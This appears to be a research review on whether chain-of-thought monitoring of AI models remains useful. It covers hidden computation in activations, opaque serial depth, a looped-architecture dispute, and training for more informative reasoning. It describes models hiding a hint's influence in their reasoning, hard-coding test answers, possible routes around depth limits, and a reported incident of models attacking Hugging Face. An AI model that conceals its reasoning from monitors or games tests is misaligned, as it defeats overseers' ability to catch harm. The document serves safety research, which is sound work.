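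Filler tokens such as dots complicate the premise about unwritten computation. DeepSeek V3 needed dots to solve many systems of equations, but a monitor can learn nothing from the dots unless it can read the model's activations, as Brauer and colleagues did.

### Reasoning that the model needs

Emmons and colleagues (2025) used hints to test whether a model's reasoning is more visible when the model needs it to reach an answer. Dhoot, who replicated the result on eleven models, reports that models readily follow simple hints, even wrong ones, but write out the computation when a hint takes real computation to use. For example, a model can just copy the letter from a hint that the answer is B, but if the hint gives the letter as the remainder of a long division, the model has to do the division, and the steps appear in the text.

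This is the most direct support for the necessity argument, but it holds only when the task takes more computation than the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Models are becoming able to do more without writing, so a hint that an older model could use only by writing out its reasoning may not require a newer one to do so.

Simple hints instead test whether a model habitually discloses what influenced its answer, and Dhoot found that training can change this habit. Dhoot planted a wrong answer in the data attached to 100 exam questions and tested public versions of the open-weight model OLMo-3 from four stages of its training, all with the same architecture. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning hid the hint's influence in 43% of the cases where the model followed the hint. The share rose above 50% after the next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of responses,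 and reinforcement learning hardly changed it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. The report alarmed safety researchers because repeated layers let a model do more computation before it writes a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), several experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

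Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that this reply does not deny that Astra uses loops. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI also disputed the report and said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not by design. Greenblatt and Pachocki agree that monitoring matters, since both co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, but they disagree about how much Astra endangers it.

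Loops are not inherently harder to monitor than layers, since passing twice through 32 layers takes as many steps as passing once through 64. Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, is also concerned that OpenAI might be able to use few loops now and increase the number later with little or no extra training. It is unclear whether adding loops would be worthwhile. One published model with 3.5 billion parameters can use 64 loops, but the largest published looped model, with 20 billion, uses only two.

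In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping has much to do with the missing text, and suggests that a stronger model needs less written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) also gives reasons other than architecture why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models through their reasoning: models now mix reasoning with messages and tool calls that developers have to supervise, they are better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them smarter without written reasoning.

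OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the model solves far more tasks than its predecessors when it cannot reason in writing. It also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains, and OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain this related change. Architecture may still have contributed to the improvement on tasks without written reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause of the drop in monitorability unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

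### Measuring opaque serial depth

Pachocki's reply depends on depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a measure of it called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as a written token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) adds the rule that a token is interpretable only if the model first learned its meaning from human text or similar material in pretraining. The invented tokens that Ramji and colleagues trained do not qualify, so a model that writes 50 of them has roughly 50 times the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass.

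For a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of d numbers and a text of n tokens, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

The logarithms arise because a network can add up numbers in pairs, so adding 8,192 of them takes 13 rounds. A model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and n = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Looping all its layers three times raises this to 15,480. Instead feeding its internal state back to the first layer for 1,000 steps, without writing words, would give a depth of about five million. Doubling the length of the text adds only one operation per layer, which fits the finding that filler gives a model more room for computation but hardly any more sequential steps.

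A developer can calculate the depth before training a model, and Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report it regularly, with outside verification. No open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. But depth is an upper limit on hidden serial work, and a model may do much less than the limit allows. A low depth also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because depth by this definition stays the same if training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish.

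Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objects that a bound on depth helps only if it is very low. A network with hundreds of layers can do a lot of computation between tokens, especially if it divides the work among many positions. By this standard, keeping depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's is not very reassuring.

A rough calculation supports the same point. The post on Astra's architecture cites an estimate from open-weight models that models with 1.3 times as many layers have twice the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long, since 1.3^2.6 ≈ 2 and 2^2.6 ≈ 6. AISI's estimates of Astra's horizon and the previous best differ by about that factor. The match may well be a coincidence, because the 1.3 figure is tentative, reusing the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and Pachocki compared Astra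 with GPT-4, not with its immediate predecessor.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test with short programs that update variables line by line, as in "d = d + 3". Models had to give the final value without writing out their reasoning. The programs that Astra solved half the time were about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol solved half the time, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4. The title refers to a possible way around the limit on computational depth. If all loops share one KV cache, a position in its first loop could read what earlier positions stored in their last loop. Results would then pass from late layers to early ones without the model writing them down, and the depth could grow with the length of the text.

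The test doesn't establish that Astra works this way, and the post calls the result surprising but not proof. Better training can teach a model to use the same layers more efficiently. A model can also shorten a chain of additions by combining them in groups, so a program with 40 updates doesn't have to take 40 serial steps.

### Able to stay silent, or in the habit of it?

Even if Astra can solve a problem without writing, it may still write its reasoning out. The difference matters for how much a monitor catches. Let w be the share of harmful runs in which the model writes the relevant reasoning, r the share of those that a monitor catches, and a the share it catches from actions alone when that reasoning is missing. The overall catch rate is

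w × r + (1 − w) × a

Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor catches 90% of cases when the model writes out the relevant reasoning (r = 0.9) and 30% when it doesn't (a = 0.3). If the model has to write the reasoning to do the task, it does so in every run (w = 1), and the monitor catches 90%. If the model can do the task without writing the reasoning, w can be lower, and how much lower depends on the model's habits. The monitor catches 78% if the model still writes the reasoning in 80% of runs, and 42% if it does so in 20%.

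Astra's habit of writing out its reasoning has weakened too. OpenAI gave a second model, the monitor, Astra's chain of thought and asked it what Astra had done, such as whether it had acted on a hint or hacked a coding test. Most of the decline in the monitor's performance came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence. Astra's reasoning was also empty or nearly empty more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when both wrote longer reasoning, so a higher reasoning effort may restore some of the evidence the monitor needs. OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* suggested a similar tradeoff, in which a smaller model that reasons longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor.

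Longer reasoning does not remove every monitoring problem. On two of the tests, one of them on health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. A change in the prompt shifted its answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that change.

Monitoring actions can make up for some of the missing text. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, in part because Astra's final answers more often disclosed its use of a hint. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal most highly destructive behavior. They are less useful for detecting harm that looks like an honest mistake, such as poor work on a safety experiment.

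The opposing reply is that a model has no need to reveal its reasoning if it can do the task without writing it out. Developers estimate w from ordinary runs, and w may be different in the rare run where a model pursues a harmful goal. Korbak and colleagues accept that when a task does not require written reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, because the harmful reasoning could take place in the activations. A clean chain of thought is therefore not proof of safety, but monitoring is still useful because a monitor can catch harmful reasoning that the model does write out.

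It is uncertain how much hidden computation a model would need to cause harm. The post on Astra's architecture lowers its earlier estimate because of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. It now estimates that twice GPT-4's depth is too little to work out a robust covert strategy in one pass, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. No experiment supports these thresholds yet. They are for elaborate plans, and a harmful one-word decision could take far less computation.

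### Training for more informative reasoning

If the habit matters, developers could try to strengthen it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. For each question x, the model writes several chains of thought with an output after each. The reward for a chain z and its output o is

reward = (1/|o|) × [ln P(o | x, z) − ln average P(o | x, zₖ)]

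where |o| is the length of the output in tokens and the average runs over all the chains zₖ written for that question. Suppose two of four chains lead to answer A and two to B, and each gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average probability of A is 0.5, so a chain that leads to A earns ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four chains give A a probability of 0.9, the reward is zero.

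This score, averaged over many attempts, estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, given the question. It resembles a test of direct effects because it swaps whole chains while holding the output fixed. But it does not measure whether the model needs its reasoning, since a model that always finds A with reasoning and never without it also scores zero. A penalty keeps the model's response to any given chain close to what it was before training, which discourages the model from developing a private code in its reasoning.

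To measure the effect on answers, Anwar and colleagues let the model continue from longer and longer parts of its reasoning. They looked for spans of text that shifted the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows the share of chains with at least one such span.

| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, first trained to reason briefly, GPQA-Diamond | 37.4% | 41.9% |
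| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 41.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, ethical judgments | 15% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, ethical judgments with a biasing cue | 24% | 32% |

All four shares rose, but the 95% intervals before and after overlap in every row. The chains also grew longer, so each had more chances to include a span that mattered. On ethical judgments with the cue, the chains more than doubled in length, and the share of spans that mattered fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. The gain is more convincing for the model trained to reason briefly, because its share of spans that mattered rose from 26.4% to 30.7%.

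A coding experiment gives stronger evidence that the change in behavior comes through the reasoning text. The original model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the test answers. After training, the share of programs that actually solved the task rose from 11% to 49%. When the team swapped chains of thought between the original and trained models, most of the gain depended on which model had written the chain. The original model could already write correct code from a good chain, but it rarely wrote a good chain itself.

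Training can help monitors predict a model's behavior from its reasoning even when the measured influence of the reasoning on the answer does not increase. This happened on three benchmarks of harmful requests, where the trained model less often wrote a plan to comply that it then did not carry out. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues that informative reasoning is not enough, because the monitor must also be able to extract the information. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three other training methods and also reports that monitoring generally improved, but the size of the gain depends on the method, the model and the monitor.

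Neither approach prevents a model from solving a problem without writing out its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would last through further training, particularly as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning.
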